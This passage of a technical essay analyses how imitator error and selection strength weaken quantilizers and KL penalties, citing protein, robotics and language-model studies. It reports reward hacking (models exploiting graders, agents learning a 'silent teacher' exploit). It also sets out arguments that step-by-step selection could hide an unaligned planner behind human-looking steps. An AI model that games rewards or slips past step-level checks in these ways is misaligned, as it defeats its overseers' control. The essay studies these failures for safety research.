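None of these cases shows selection favouring a generative model's own errors. The best candidate for such an error is repetition. Protein language models learn to predict amino acids from their neighbours, much as text models predict words, and they tend to generate repetitive sequences. *Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models* (2026) compared generated sequences with natural ones from three databases. The generated ones were more repetitive, and their folds were predicted with less confidence. One model, ProtGPT2, tended to repeat short patterns such as AGAGAG, while another, ESM3, produced long runs of a single amino acid.

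In *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness*, Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2025) showed why such models rate repeats so highly. They added a second copy of a protein to the end of the first and had ESM2, a widely used model, predict each amino acid in turn. Its uncertainty almost vanished, because it could copy the answer from the other half. The same happened with doubled strings of random amino acids. When they changed one amino acid in the second copy to a chemically absurd one, the model predicted the same absurd amino acid at the matching position in the first.

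This undermines the use of a generative model as a restraint. A designer who relies on ESM2's scores to confirm that a protein looks natural would approve a doubled random string more readily than most real proteins. These scores don't establish how readily a model would generate such strings, since it would first have to invent the part that it repeats. The flaw also depends on the type of network. LC-PLM, which has a different architecture, grew more confident as repeats accumulated but never became certain.

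Selection favours repeats only if the predictor also scores them highly, as it sometimes does. In *Off-Manifold Collapse in Guided Protein Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered ESM-2 towards soluble proteins by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. Under strong steering, it produced a chain made only of glycine. The solubility predictor gave this chain a 0.99 chance of being soluble, while a structure predictor's confidence that it would fold was only 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across a set of sequences, stronger steering raised predicted solubility from 0.12 to 0.38 and cut folding confidence from 0.66 to 0.32. Folding confidence had already dropped to 0.60 before predicted solubility changed much.

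Steering changes the generator itself, so it can produce chains that the original model would almost never generate, and the 1/q cap doesn't apply. Zhang and colleagues also filtered a set of steered outputs, keeping only sequences whose internal activations looked like those of natural proteins. The filter kept 16% of them and raised folding confidence from 0.40 to 0.65. Average predicted solubility rose from 0.40 to 0.49, so the rejected sequences must have averaged about 0.39. The typical error therefore scored below the typical good sequence, even though one error scored 0.99. As with the earlier bell curves of different widths, a mild filter on solubility might remove such errors while a strict one selected them. These results are all computational, and the filter can only help while some acceptable sequences remain.

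The counting test described earlier would show whether ordinary selection has this problem. One could rank an unsteered model's sequences by predicted solubility and count the repetitive ones at each selection strength. The test would need no laboratory work, because a program can recognise repeats.

### Guidance makes strict selection cheap

Filtering has a practical limit, since finding each design in the top millionth takes about a million samples. A quantilizer relies on this limit for its safety, but *Reward-Guided Discrete Diffusion via Clean-Sample Markov Chain* (2026) treats it as a defect, because good designs to which the model assigns low probability may never turn up, however many samples one draws.

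*Guidance* removes much of the cost. Xiong, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *ProteinGuide*, apply Bayes' rule at each step as the model writes a sequence, so that each new amino acid already takes the predictor into account. If the calculation is exact, the result is a sample from p(x|y), the distribution that Brookes and colleagues were after. The cap on each design's probability is still one over the chance of meeting the target. But the designer no longer pays for a smaller q with more samples, and so loses a natural brake on selection strength. (Their faster version is approximate, in which case even the cap holds only roughly.)

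Searching a learned generative model can work very well. Xiong and colleagues used guidance to redesign a base editor, an enzyme that changes single letters of DNA. They measured one library of 2,000 variants, trained a predictor on the results, and used it to guide two generative models. One round produced a more efficient editor than seven rounds of directed evolution, the traditional method of mutating and selecting, had achieved. The predictor had learned from measurements of the exact activity they wanted, in the enzyme they were changing, so the proxy was unusually close to the goal.

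Many studies have no such check. Yang, Chu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Steering Generative Models with Experimental Data for Protein Fitness Optimization* that most earlier work optimized stand-in rewards, relied on large labelled datasets, or both, which makes it hard to know how well the methods would work in a real laboratory campaign. They found guidance useful with only a few hundred labelled sequences.

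### Benchmarks without a laboratory

A new design has no recorded measurement, so a benchmark needs another way to determine how good it is. Mathematical test functions are quick and exact, but Kim and colleagues warn that they tend to be too smooth. Changing one amino acid in a real protein can destroy the protein's function.

The usual alternative is to train a second model on more data and treat its predictions as the truth, as Brookes et al. and Fannjiang and Listgarten both did. This can reveal a predictor's errors, but it is much worse at revealing a generative model's errors, because the second model predicts a brightness or a temperature for any input, including a protein that would never fold or a material that couldn't exist. These benchmarks can therefore miss almost all of the imitator's errors.

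Using the same kind of score to guide the search and to judge its results is even riskier. *Scaling Atomistic Protein Binder Design with Generative Pretraining and Test-Time Compute* (2026) searches among a generative model's proposals with structure-prediction confidence as a possible reward, and counts a design as successful if it passes thresholds on confidence and predicted shape. Such scores are a reasonable choice because they correlate with laboratory success among designed binders. But a correlation across ordinary designs may not hold for designs found by searching for the highest scores. Wicky and colleagues' first 150 proteins, for example, had all passed a confidence threshold.

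## Would more data or a better imitator solve the problem?

A better imitator, with fewer mistakes for selection to bring out, solves the problem in situations like those in the demonstrations. It is less clear that it would do so in new situations, and there is an argument that an optimiser could exploit even an ideal imitator with unlimited data.

### Familiar situations

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* measures an imitator's error by the squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum of (√γ̂(a) − √γ(a))² over all actions. After n demonstrations, this sum is at most 2 ln(M/δ)/n, where M is the number of candidate models and δ is the chance that the bound fails. A non-human action has γ(a) = 0, so it adds its full probability γ̂(a) to the sum. The error mass therefore has the same upper bound.

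With a million candidate models and n demonstrations, the error mass is at most 34/n with 95% confidence. Real networks have far more than a million possible settings. If writing the settings down takes a million bits, the bound is uninformative below about 1.4 million demonstrations, though networks usually need much less data than such counting arguments imply. The result also assumes that one of the candidate models matches the human exactly.

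Suppose the error mass ε is 10/n, every error outscores every human action, and the bakery owner accepts errors in up to 1% of the quantilizer's choices. Errors make up ε/q of those choices, so the smallest safe q is 100ε, or 1,000/n. The last column assumes that human scores follow a standard normal distribution.

| Demonstrations (n) | Error mass (ε) | Smallest safe q | Average score of selected human actions |
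|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 100% (no selection) | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 1.75 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 2.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 3.37 |

Ten times as much data allows selection that is ten times as strict, although the gain in score gets smaller each time.

More data also restores most of the 1/q guarantee. In the earlier example, where each error had a hidden cost of 100, an error mass of one in 10,000 is low enough to keep the expected hidden cost within twice the bound calculated from the human's record, for every q. If the error mass is 10/n after n demonstrations, reaching that level takes 100,000 demonstrations.

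The error mass may fall much more slowly than 1/n. If it fell at the rates Cao and colleagues estimated for rare items, ten times as much data would allow selection to be about twice as strict for computer code and about a quarter stricter for stories.

Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives a similar guarantee for an imitator that follows Bayes' rule. It gives each possible model of the human a prior weight, predicts with the weighted average, and updates the weights after every action. If the true model has prior weight w, then KL(γ‖γ̂), summed over every decision the human ever makes, is at most ln(1/w). For a weight of one in a million, that is 13.8 nats. The error mass at each step is at most the divergence at that step, so if the imitator proposed one action at every step while the human kept acting, it would make at most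 13.8 non-human proposals on average, however long this went on.

Both guarantees average over the situations that arise when the human is in charge. A situation that comes up one time in a million hardly affects the average, so an imitator can do very well on average and still be badly wrong in that situation.

### New situations

Experiments with robots give some evidence about whether more data helps an imitator in new situations. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes experiments with over 40,000 human demonstrations of tasks such as pouring water. Cloned policies did better in new environments as the number of training environments grew, but extra demonstrations in the same environments soon stopped helping. Fifty demonstrations in each of 32 environments were enough for about 90% success in new environments with new objects.

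*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that more of the same data helped much less for the two robot policies it studied. Success fell by at least 42 percentage points when the researchers swapped the positions of objects or asked for a different target. In 69% of 381 tests of one policy, the robot carried out a familiar movement, usually one that no longer fitted the task, and it moved incoherently in only 4%. A gap of at least 34 points remained when the researchers trained policies on amounts ranging from a quarter of the original data to all of it.

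Data helped when the same instruction called for different movements in different scenes. With 400 demonstrations for each policy, these examples and a training method that pairs them raised a real robot's success at unseen positions from 3 in 40 to 35 in 40. In *Failing Forward* (2026), adding corrected mistakes to the data also raised success on three tasks in unfamiliar scenes, from 11–16% to 41–55%.

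Training loss is a poor indicator of these failures. *LangForce* (2026) describes a policy that never saw its instructions and still reached a training loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for a policy that did see them. The policy without instructions almost never succeeded in a simulator that looked different from its training scenes.

More data can help a lot in new situations if it covers the kind of change the robot will meet. The remaining errors could still be a problem for a quantilizer, because a smooth movement towards the wrong object might well score higher than a clumsy attempt to reach the right one.

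### Two small divergences and an infinite one

In a 2025 paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Cohen and colleagues argue that more data won't make a KL limit safe for an advanced agent. They first prove that KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, using a case like the bread-subscription example. Suppose the human never takes a certain action, the imitator takes it with a small probability, and the agent's policy copies the imitator exactly. Then KL(human‖imitator) is close to zero and KL(policy‖imitator) is zero, but KL(policy‖human) is infinite.

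More data lowers p, the probability that the imitator gives to an action the human would never take, but KL(policy‖human) stays infinite until p is exactly zero. A policy that only copies the imitator does little harm, because it takes the action very rarely. The danger is that an optimiser can raise that probability. If the agent's KL divergence from the imitator can be as large as B nats, the agent can switch completely to any behaviour that has a probability of at least e⁻ᴮ under the imitator.

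Other measures of distance may be worse than KL divergence. For example, if an agent's total variation distance from the imitator were limited to 1%, the agent could still move 1% of its probability to the highest-scoring action, even if the imitator were perfect and the human never took that action. A KL limit prevents this when the imitator is perfect.

### Why an ideal imitator keeps simple possibilities open

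Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. It gives every program that might be producing the data a prior weight of 2^(−length in bits), so shorter programs start with more weight.

Suppose such an imitator has watched the bakery's adviser for years, and then a supplier offers unlimited credit for the first time.

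1. Take any program that predicts the adviser's plans. Add an instruction to it: once a supplier has offered unlimited credit, do whatever brings the expected score above a target v.
2. The instruction adds Δ bits to the program. It has to describe the event, the proxy utility and the target, and it needs a fixed amount of code to search for a suitable policy. (Strictly, it describes the target multiplied by the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far.)
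3. Each extra bit halves the prior weight, so the modified program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.
4. Until the event happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no demonstration can favour one over the other. The ratio of their weights is the same after a hundred plans as after a billion.
5. Every program has a modified version of this kind. When the event happens, the modified versions hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, so the imitator gives the score-seeking behaviour at least 2^(−Δ) of its probability.
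6. An agent that now switches to this behaviour has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, over the rest of its life. (The limit printed in the theorem, Δ/log 2, is looser than the proof allows.)

Even if the adviser would certainly refuse unlimited credit, nothing he has done shows this directly, so an open-minded imitator can't rule out that he would accept it and chase profit. The theorem allows v to be anything below the best achievable score, so the behaviour can be close to pure maximisation.

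More data removes some of these opportunities, because an event can be new only once. As simple events happen, Δ has to grow to describe the ones that are left. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Their proof uses the fact that some distant timesteps have short descriptions. "Step one trillion" takes only a few words, and so do some vastly larger numbers, so there is always a simple event ahead. An agent could copy the imitator exactly until such an event, which would use none of its KL allowance, and then use the whole allowance for switching.

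They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions all the time, despite enormous datasets.

### What this means for a quantilizer

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the imitator does. KL(quantilizer‖imitator) is the average logarithm of the ratio between their two probabilities for an action, so it is at most ln(1/q), which is 2.3 nats for q = 0.1 and 6.9 nats for q = 0.001.

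If the top-scoring behaviour has probability m under the imitator, a q-quantilizer chooses it with probability m/q, or every time if m is at least q. Suppose the extra instruction takes 20 bits, so that m is about one in a million. A 0.1-quantilizer would then choose the score-seeking behaviour about one time in 100,000, and a 0.001-quantilizer about one time in 1,000. It would be chosen every time only if q were about one in a million or less.

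The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that mild quantilization fails. It guarantees that the behaviour fills a 0.1-quantilizer only if Δ is at most about 3 bits, which is hardly enough to describe anything. However, 2^(−Δ) is only the minimum probability that an imitator gives the behaviour, and the actual probability may be much higher.

The theorem does limit how small q can safely be in new situations. In the table above, the smallest safe q fell in proportion to 1/n without limit. With a 20-bit instruction and the same 1% tolerance, the smallest safe q can't fall below about one in 10,000. In that example, ten million demonstrations would bring it down to this level, and more data would not make stricter selection safe.

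A common reply to Cohen and colleagues is that their result concerns reinforcement learning over a long life, whereas a quantilizer may make only one choice. This reply is good if the quantilizer draws one complete plan and stops, but weaker if it selects at every step, because the KL allowances add up. Suppose the extra instruction takes 100 bits, or 69 nats. At q = 0.1, the total allowance reaches 69 nats after thirty decisions. The quantilizer would not necessarily switch to score-seeking actions, since they would have to keep ranking near the top, but the KL limit would no longer prevent the switch.

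### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text. An agent played a teacher talking to a student, and Mixtral wrote the student's lines. The agent's reward was the sentiment of each reply, which another model rated from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Mixtral was also the imitator that the agent had to stay close to.

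The usual method subtracts a fixed penalty for each unit of KL divergence. The researchers couldn't get this to work because the agent either ignored the penalty once it had found a rewarding strategy, or never learned anything. Instead, they built a network that kept each conversation of 256 tokens within a fixed KL budget. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned much less than the others.

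The agents learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher tends to get a silent student, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns 0.5. Silent exchanges also use few tokens, so many fit in a conversation. The 20-nat agents switched from double to single spacing to fit in more.

The first few silences used most of the divergence budget. Once the transcript showed a pattern of empty lines, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so further silence added almost no divergence. The 10-nat agents didn't have enough budget to keep the student silent every time, but they used nearly all of it trying. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation without raising the budget, silence remained about as common for the 10-nat agents and became more common for the 20-nat ones. A low average divergence per token therefore gives little protection in a long conversation.

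GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the teacher with less optimisation behind it.

| Comparison | Less optimised teacher judged better | Less optimised teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against 20-nat agents | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Mixtral against 10-nat agents | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 10-nat agents against 20-nat agents | 82.3% | 85.7% |

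Cohen and colleagues argue that the agents had moved further from people than from Mixtral. They note that e¹⁰ is about 22,000, and find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agents were more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the training data, though within 10 nats of Mixtral.

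This is plausible, but nobody measured how often such silences occur. Mixtral's training data probably includes blank forms and badly copied transcripts, so empty lines may be more common there than in real conversations. The reward was also faulty because it let the teacher earn points by ending the conversation.

The budgets were large for a quantilizer. A quantilizer that could move 10 nats from its base would have a q of one in 22,000, and one that could move 20 nats would have a q of about one in 485 million. Best-of-N with a thousand candidates moves at most about 6 nats.

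Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. The agent exploited silence, a simple behaviour that the imitator hadn't ruled out. But silence is simple for reasons other than being optimal, so the experiment doesn't show that near-optimal behaviours are simple *because* they are optimal, as the theorem requires. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and say their systems were too weak to show the predicted failure in full.

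The objective itself may cause the narrowing to one behaviour. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that when the KL penalty is weak, the best possible policy tends to concentrate on a single high-reward region, whatever algorithm finds it.

### Do real networks behave this way?

Real networks are not Solomonoff inductors, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction is an idealisation of very careful, open-minded reasoning, so if it has a problem, we should be wary of the same problem as real systems become more careful and open-minded.

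*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies what happens when a network only approximates such a predictor. A small shortfall in training causes only a small extra error on average across all the environments the network might face. But in an environment with a low prior weight w, a shortfall of η bits can add an error of order η/w. For example, if η is 0.01 and w is one in a million, the limit on the total squared prediction error rises from about 14 to about 11,000. To prove that errors of this order can occur, Li and Teng take a good predictor and replace its predictions with random guesses after a rare opening sequence, which barely affects the average loss.

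This weakens the theorem but doesn't make real imitators safe. In a new situation, a real network might give score-seeking behaviour much less or much more probability than the theorem requires, and training does little to determine which.

Others hope that staying close to the base model will prevent surprises in practice. The forum post *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* suggests that training methods that change a model's behaviour gradually should make bizarre strategies rarer. One reader replied that a KL penalty mostly acts on individual sentences, so a model could still write long, beautiful paragraphs whose natural conclusion is to cheat. *RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, found that among the many solutions to a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach ones with a low KL divergence from the original model. That is reassuring only if the nearest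 solution is also something a human would do, and the teacher's silence was close to Mixtral's behaviour but probably far from any person's.

A more practical solution might be for the system to stop when it notices that a situation is new. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) tests failure detectors for cloned robot policies by moving objects, changing their colours or adding extra ones. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. Such detectors could catch many of the changes that matter to a robot, but the events in the theorem don't have to look unusual. Every date is also new when it arrives, so a detector that reacted to everything new would never let the system act. It has to distinguish changes that might alter what the human would do from those that wouldn't.

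### Later tests with language models

Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models used KL regularisation, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some newer models, including GLM-4.5, leave it out.

Tests on newer models suggest that the KL penalty is often either too weak to stop reward hacking or so strong that it stops learning. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to score well with a judge model, without a KL penalty and with penalties of four increasing strengths. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar at every setting. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without a penalty exploited its grader up to 49.8% of the time. A strong penalty cut this to zero, but accuracy stayed within 3 percentage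 points of the untrained model's. KL divergence measures only how unlikely a behaviour was before training, and a useful new skill can be as unlikely as an exploit.

Neither study compares the trained model with the people it imitates, so neither shows how much a better imitator would have helped. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) makes this easier to calculate by proving that, under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Answers with equal rewards therefore keep their original probability ratio.

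Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and finds a cheat 1% of the time, and both get full marks. Cheats then make up about 3% of the accepted answers both before and after training, however weak the penalty. They also make up about 3% of the answers from a quantilizer that keeps only those with full marks. In this case, a better imitator that cheats half as often would also cheat about half as often after selection.

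The result is very different if a cheat can score higher than a correct answer. With β = 0.1 and an extra reward of 0.5 for cheating, the ratio of cheats to correct answers rises by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. The model would go from one cheat for every 30 correct answers to about five for every correct answer.

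## Does imitator error turn a quantilizer into an ordinary optimizer?

Suppose the imitator has an error mass of 0.1%, and every error scores higher than anything the human would do. Once q falls to 0.1%, the quantilizer selects only errors, and the human arguably no longer influences its choices. If the bakery's adviser had been reckless, lazy or brilliant, but his plans still scored below the same errors, the quantilizer would choose the same plans with the same probabilities. It would be picking non-human actions because they score well, which is what Taylor designed quantilizers to prevent.

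This is right about the adviser, although the errors come from a model trained on his plans and will probably look something like his work. But losing the human's restraint isn't the same as becoming an ordinary optimizer, which picks the highest-scoring action however unlikely it was beforehand. For a language model, ordinary optimization means training only to maximise a reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains that the best possible model under such training puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, even when the reward is exactly right.

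### Three regimes

Suppose the bakery's imitator makes two errors. In 0.1% of cases, it proposes the prepaid subscriptions, which have a projected profit of 300. One time in a billion, it proposes selling the same shop to ten buyers, which has a projected profit of 1,000. The adviser's own plans all have projected profits close to 100.

| Fraction kept (q) | Adviser's plans | Prepaid subscriptions | Selling one shop ten times |
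|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 1% | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.2% | 50% | 50% | 1 in 2 million |
| 0.01% | never | almost always | 1 in 100,000 |
| One in a billion | never | never | always |

When q is far above the error mass, the system works as a quantilizer of the adviser, with occasional errors. The adviser's record still limits the harm from the 99% of choices that are his, so the owner's main concern is how much harm the other 1% could do.

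When q is near the error mass, a small change in either one can greatly change the share of errors among the selected actions. If the error mass is 0.1%, tightening q from 1% to 0.1% raises that share from 10% to 100%. An engineer who knows the error mass only to within a factor of ten can't tell whether such a system mostly follows the adviser or ignores him.

When q is well below the error mass, none of the adviser's plans are left to choose from, but the quantilizer still draws from the remaining errors in proportion to the imitator's probabilities. At q = 0.01%, it sells the shop ten times in one run out of 100,000, whereas an ordinary optimizer would do so on every run. Whether this makes the quantilizer safer depends on which errors cause the harm. If the subscriptions would ruin the bakery anyway, committing fraud less often does little to protect it.

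The quantilizer becomes a maximiser over everything the imitator can produce only as q approaches zero. For a typical language model, that means every possible text, because the network gives every token at least a tiny probability. In practice, sampling can't get near this limit. To find texts that a reward model would overrate, Kwa and colleagues changed tokens step by step to raise the score. Their best text had a log-probability of about −1,340 nats under the language model, which is a probability of roughly one in 10⁵⁸². The search took a thousand steps, whereas best-of-N would need around 10⁵⁸² samples to have a good chance of finding the same text.

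However, a single action can start an optimizer. Suppose one of the imitator's plans is to run a program that searches for the most profitable scheme and carries it out. This plan may well have the highest expected profit. If it does, and the imitator proposes it 0.1% of the time, a 0.001-quantilizer will always choose it, and q will not limit how hard the program then optimizes.

In its announcement of Taylor's work, MIRI said that an agent that accepts any good enough plan might delegate by building a maximiser, since maximising is a very effective way to get a good enough result. MIRI argued that a quantilizer would avoid this if delegation were very unlikely under its base distribution. Delegation may not be so unlikely under a learned imitator, and Cohen and colleagues' theorem gives a reason to expect that even an ideal imitator assigns some probability to score-seeking behaviour.

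### Compared with a KL penalty

A KL-penalised agent is a useful comparison, because it also starts from the imitator but has no fixed cap. It maximises average proxy utility minus 1/β times its KL divergence from the imitator, so a larger β means a weaker penalty. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof that the best such agent follows the exponential rule described earlier:

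1. Multiply the imitator's probability for each action by exp(βU), then divide by Z, the imitator's average of exp(βU), so that the results sum to one. Call this distribution T.
2. For any policy π, the penalised objective equals (1/β) ln Z − (1/β) KL(π‖T).
3. The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π is T, so T is the unique best policy.

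Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the imitator as the prior and exp(βU) as the evidence. Quantilizing is also a Bayesian update, but its evidence is only whether an action falls in the top fraction q, so it multiplies an action's probability by at most 1/q. The corresponding factor in Korbak and colleagues' update is exp(βU)/Z, which can be enormous if one action scores far above the rest.

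Here is the same bakery imitator under a KL penalty:

| β | Adviser's plans | Prepaid subscriptions | Selling one shop ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0008% |
| 0.02 | 89.3% | 4.9% | 5.9% |
| 0.03 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

On subscriptions alone, the agent looks safer at β = 0.01 than a 0.1-quantilizer. At β = 0.03, it commits fraud almost every time. Even at β = 0.02, where the agent is only 1.1 nats from the imitator, it is 59 million times as likely as the imitator to commit fraud. A quantilizer at the same distance would keep the top 32% of the imitator's actions and be about three times as likely as the imitator to commit fraud.

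The size of a score also affects a KL-penalised agent's choices, whereas a quantilizer uses only the ranking. If an error in the spreadsheet raised the fraud's projected profit from 1,000 to 10,000, the quantilizer's choices wouldn't change, but the penalised agent would choose the fraud almost every time, even at β = 0.01.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that limiting the scores caps how much the penalised agent can raise any action's probability. If every score lies between −B and B, the agent makes no action more than exp(2βB) times as likely as the imitator does. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the agent's behaviour, so a range of 0 to 1,000 counts as B = 500. At β = 0.02, the cap is then about 485 million. A 0.1-quantilizer has a cap of 10, and to match it, 2βB would have to be at most 2.3.

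*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that with bounded rewards, these exponentially weighted policies have the pure maximiser as their limit, just as a quantilizer does as q goes to zero.

They can also look alike under milder selection. When Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-N with exponential weighting, the highest gold score rose with the amount of labelled data in the same way. But they weighted a pool of 8,192 sampled answers per prompt, each starting with equal probability. No answer in the pool could become more than 8,192 times as likely, and a one-in-a-billion answer would almost certainly not be in the pool, so the experiment couldn't reveal the difference that matters here.

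Kwa and colleagues suspect that an agent with a fixed KL limit would do best by making its rare exploits more extreme while letting the quality of its other answers fall. A quantilizer gets no such benefit, because an action already in the top fraction doesn't become more likely when its score rises. Bad scores can still affect a quantilizer, as the earlier results on heavy-tailed errors showed.

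A third design adds an imitation term to the score and picks the action with the highest total. Carey points out that this can be as dangerous as optimizing outright. When actions vary continuously, as a robot's movements do, the human has zero probability of taking any exact action, so a rule that always picks a single action has no limit on its worst-case harm.

### An optimizer with a few bits

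One objection from forum discussions is that a quantilizer was never anything but an optimizer with a short output. On this view, a q-quantilizer does about as well as an ordinary optimizer that can write only log₂(1/q) bits, which is 6.6 bits at q = 1%. The argument runs in both directions:

1. Make a long numbered list of random strategies. About one in every 1/q of them belongs to the top fraction, so the first of these probably appears within a few times 1/q entries. Writing down its number takes about log₂(1/q) bits, so an optimizer with that many bits can name a strategy as good as the quantilizer's.
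2. If the best short strategy takes n bits to write, roughly one in 2ⁿ random strategies will carry it out. A quantilizer with q somewhat below 2⁻ⁿ therefore does at least as well.

The first half works for any base distribution, but the second needs one that gives every short strategy a reasonable probability. A human's distribution doesn't do this. For example, the instruction "sell the shop ten times" is very short, but the adviser would never follow it.

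More importantly, two 6.6-bit optimizers can be very different machines, depending on what is on the list they choose from. With 6.6 bits, an optimizer can choose the best of about a hundred competent proposals from the adviser, but if it selects from random strings of letters and spaces, it can't even fix the first two characters.

Imitator error changes what is on the list. If 1% of the imitator's drafts are errors, a list of a hundred contains one on average, so about 6.6 bits of selection is enough to find and select an error. With an error mass of 0.1%, it takes about 10 bits, and finding the one-in-a-billion fraud takes about 30. Counting bits is therefore a fair way to compare selection strength with error mass, but we still need to know the error mass.

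*RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) applies similar reasoning to prompts. A language model that continues a prompt acts like a quantilizer whose q is the chance that a human would have written that prompt, so the guarantee is very weak. If each word of a twenty-word prompt had a one in 100 chance of coming next, q would be 10⁻⁴⁰. This bound seems too pessimistic for the bakery. The bound compares the model's output with all human writing, while the owner cares about what her adviser would write in reply to this request. If the imitator is accurate for the request, it doesn't matter that the request is rare. The worry is much more serious for prompts that no human has ever had to answer.

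### Do power and danger rise together?

The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues more broadly that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the learned model underneath it to the extent that it is more powerful, because the added danger and the added power both come from choosing outputs that the model rarely produces. If someone asks the model for a very capable biologist's plan and keeps the best of many samples, the model may imitate a better biologist than any now alive, or it may imitate a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist. According to the post, there is no apparent way to prevent the deceptive imitation as q shrinks.

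Stronger selection also takes much more computing power. A thousand samples give about 10 bits of selection, and a million give only 20. The post suggests that training a larger model for longer would probably use the computing power better.

However, a more powerful quantilizer isn't necessarily more dangerous. The limit on hidden cost always rises in proportion to 1/q, but the actual cost depends on how high the harmful actions score, as in the earlier examples. The post's claim is best read as a warning about what the owner can guarantee.

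MIRI's announcement mentions "targeted-impact" quantilization as a possible way around the trade-off. It requires low impact only within a restricted domain. The post's author couldn't see how this improves on ordinary quantilization, since the resulting rule looked identical.

A commenter on the post replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems with no generative model, not safer than the generative model itself. That seems the right comparison here. The quantilizer at q = 0.01% ignored the adviser completely, yet it was 100,000 times less likely than a maximiser to choose the fraud. The same commenter thought the trade-off mattered less than the risk that the training distribution was never safe.

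### Selecting again at every step

So far the quantilizer has made one choice. If it makes ten in a row and keeps the top tenth of actions each time, each action can be ten times as likely as under the imitator, so the complete sequence can be 10¹⁰ times as likely.

Quantilizing each step separately can produce an ordinary optimizer even with a perfect imitator. Suppose a fraud takes ten steps, such as collecting deposits, opening a second account and delaying a supplier's payment. The adviser takes each step one time in ten, for innocent and unrelated reasons, so he would take all ten only once in ten billion attempts. If the quantilizer scores each step by the profit it will eventually lead to, and the fraud is the most profitable course, then the fraud's next step always ranks first and exactly fills the top tenth, so the quantilizer is certain to carry out the whole fraud.

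Some forum commenters have made this argument in general terms. They accept that quantilizing may be safe when the result is just a slightly lucky imitation of a person. But they warn that repeated selection could produce an unaligned planner that pursues its own goals through human-looking steps, so that someone checking each step would find nothing strange.

The argument depends on the score accounting for a step's later effects. If the quantilizer ranked steps only by the money they brought in that day, it would not favour a step for making fraud possible the next day. The Q-functions in the robot experiments do account for later effects.

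Imitator error makes this easier. If the imitator doubles the probability of each step, from 10% to 20%, the full sequence is 1,024 times as likely before any selection. Keeping the top fifth at each step is then enough to guarantee the fraud.

One remedy is to quantilize complete sequences. If the imitator were accurate, a 0.1-quantilizer that ranked whole ten-step plans would commit this fraud at most once in a billion runs. But the system would have to choose a plan, or at least a policy, before it starts. Another remedy is to select less strictly at each step. To hold the total ratio at ten, the quantilizer could keep the top 79% of actions at each of ten steps, or the top 99.8% at each of a thousand, which is hardly any selection.

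A third possibility is to limit how often the agent reaches any given situation, relative to how often the human does. This protects against harms that are visible in a single situation, such as an empty till. It wouldn't stop a fraud whose individual steps are all harmless, unless the description of each situation included the steps that led to it.

### When the reduction holds

"Becoming an optimizer" can mean several things, and imitator error isn't necessary for all of them.

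| What happens | When it happens | Does it need imitator error? |
|---|---|---|
| The human's probabilities stop affecting the choice | q is no larger than the mass of errors that outscore every human action | Yes |
| The highest-scoring action wins every time | q is no larger than the imitator's probability for that action | No |
| The system hands over to an optimizer | Actions that delegate fill most of the top fraction | Only if the human wouldn't delegate |
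| The system follows the best long plan | The score looks ahead, and every step of the plan ranks first with a probability of at least q | No |

Imitator error usually doesn't turn a quantilizer into an ordinary optimizer when it makes a single choice and q is well above the error mass. The error makes the quantilizer less safe, but unlike a maximiser, it still can't raise any action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q. When q is below the error mass, the human's behaviour no longer limits what the quantilizer chooses, but it becomes a true maximiser only if it delegates or if one action dominates the top of the ranking.

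The last row is the most worrying because a system can meet its condition at q = 10%, which would be mild selection for a single choice. A system that takes many small steps, choosing each for its long-run score, could behave like an ordinary optimizer even when its imitator's errors are far too rare to determine any single choice.

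## Can penalising uncertainty keep selection honest?

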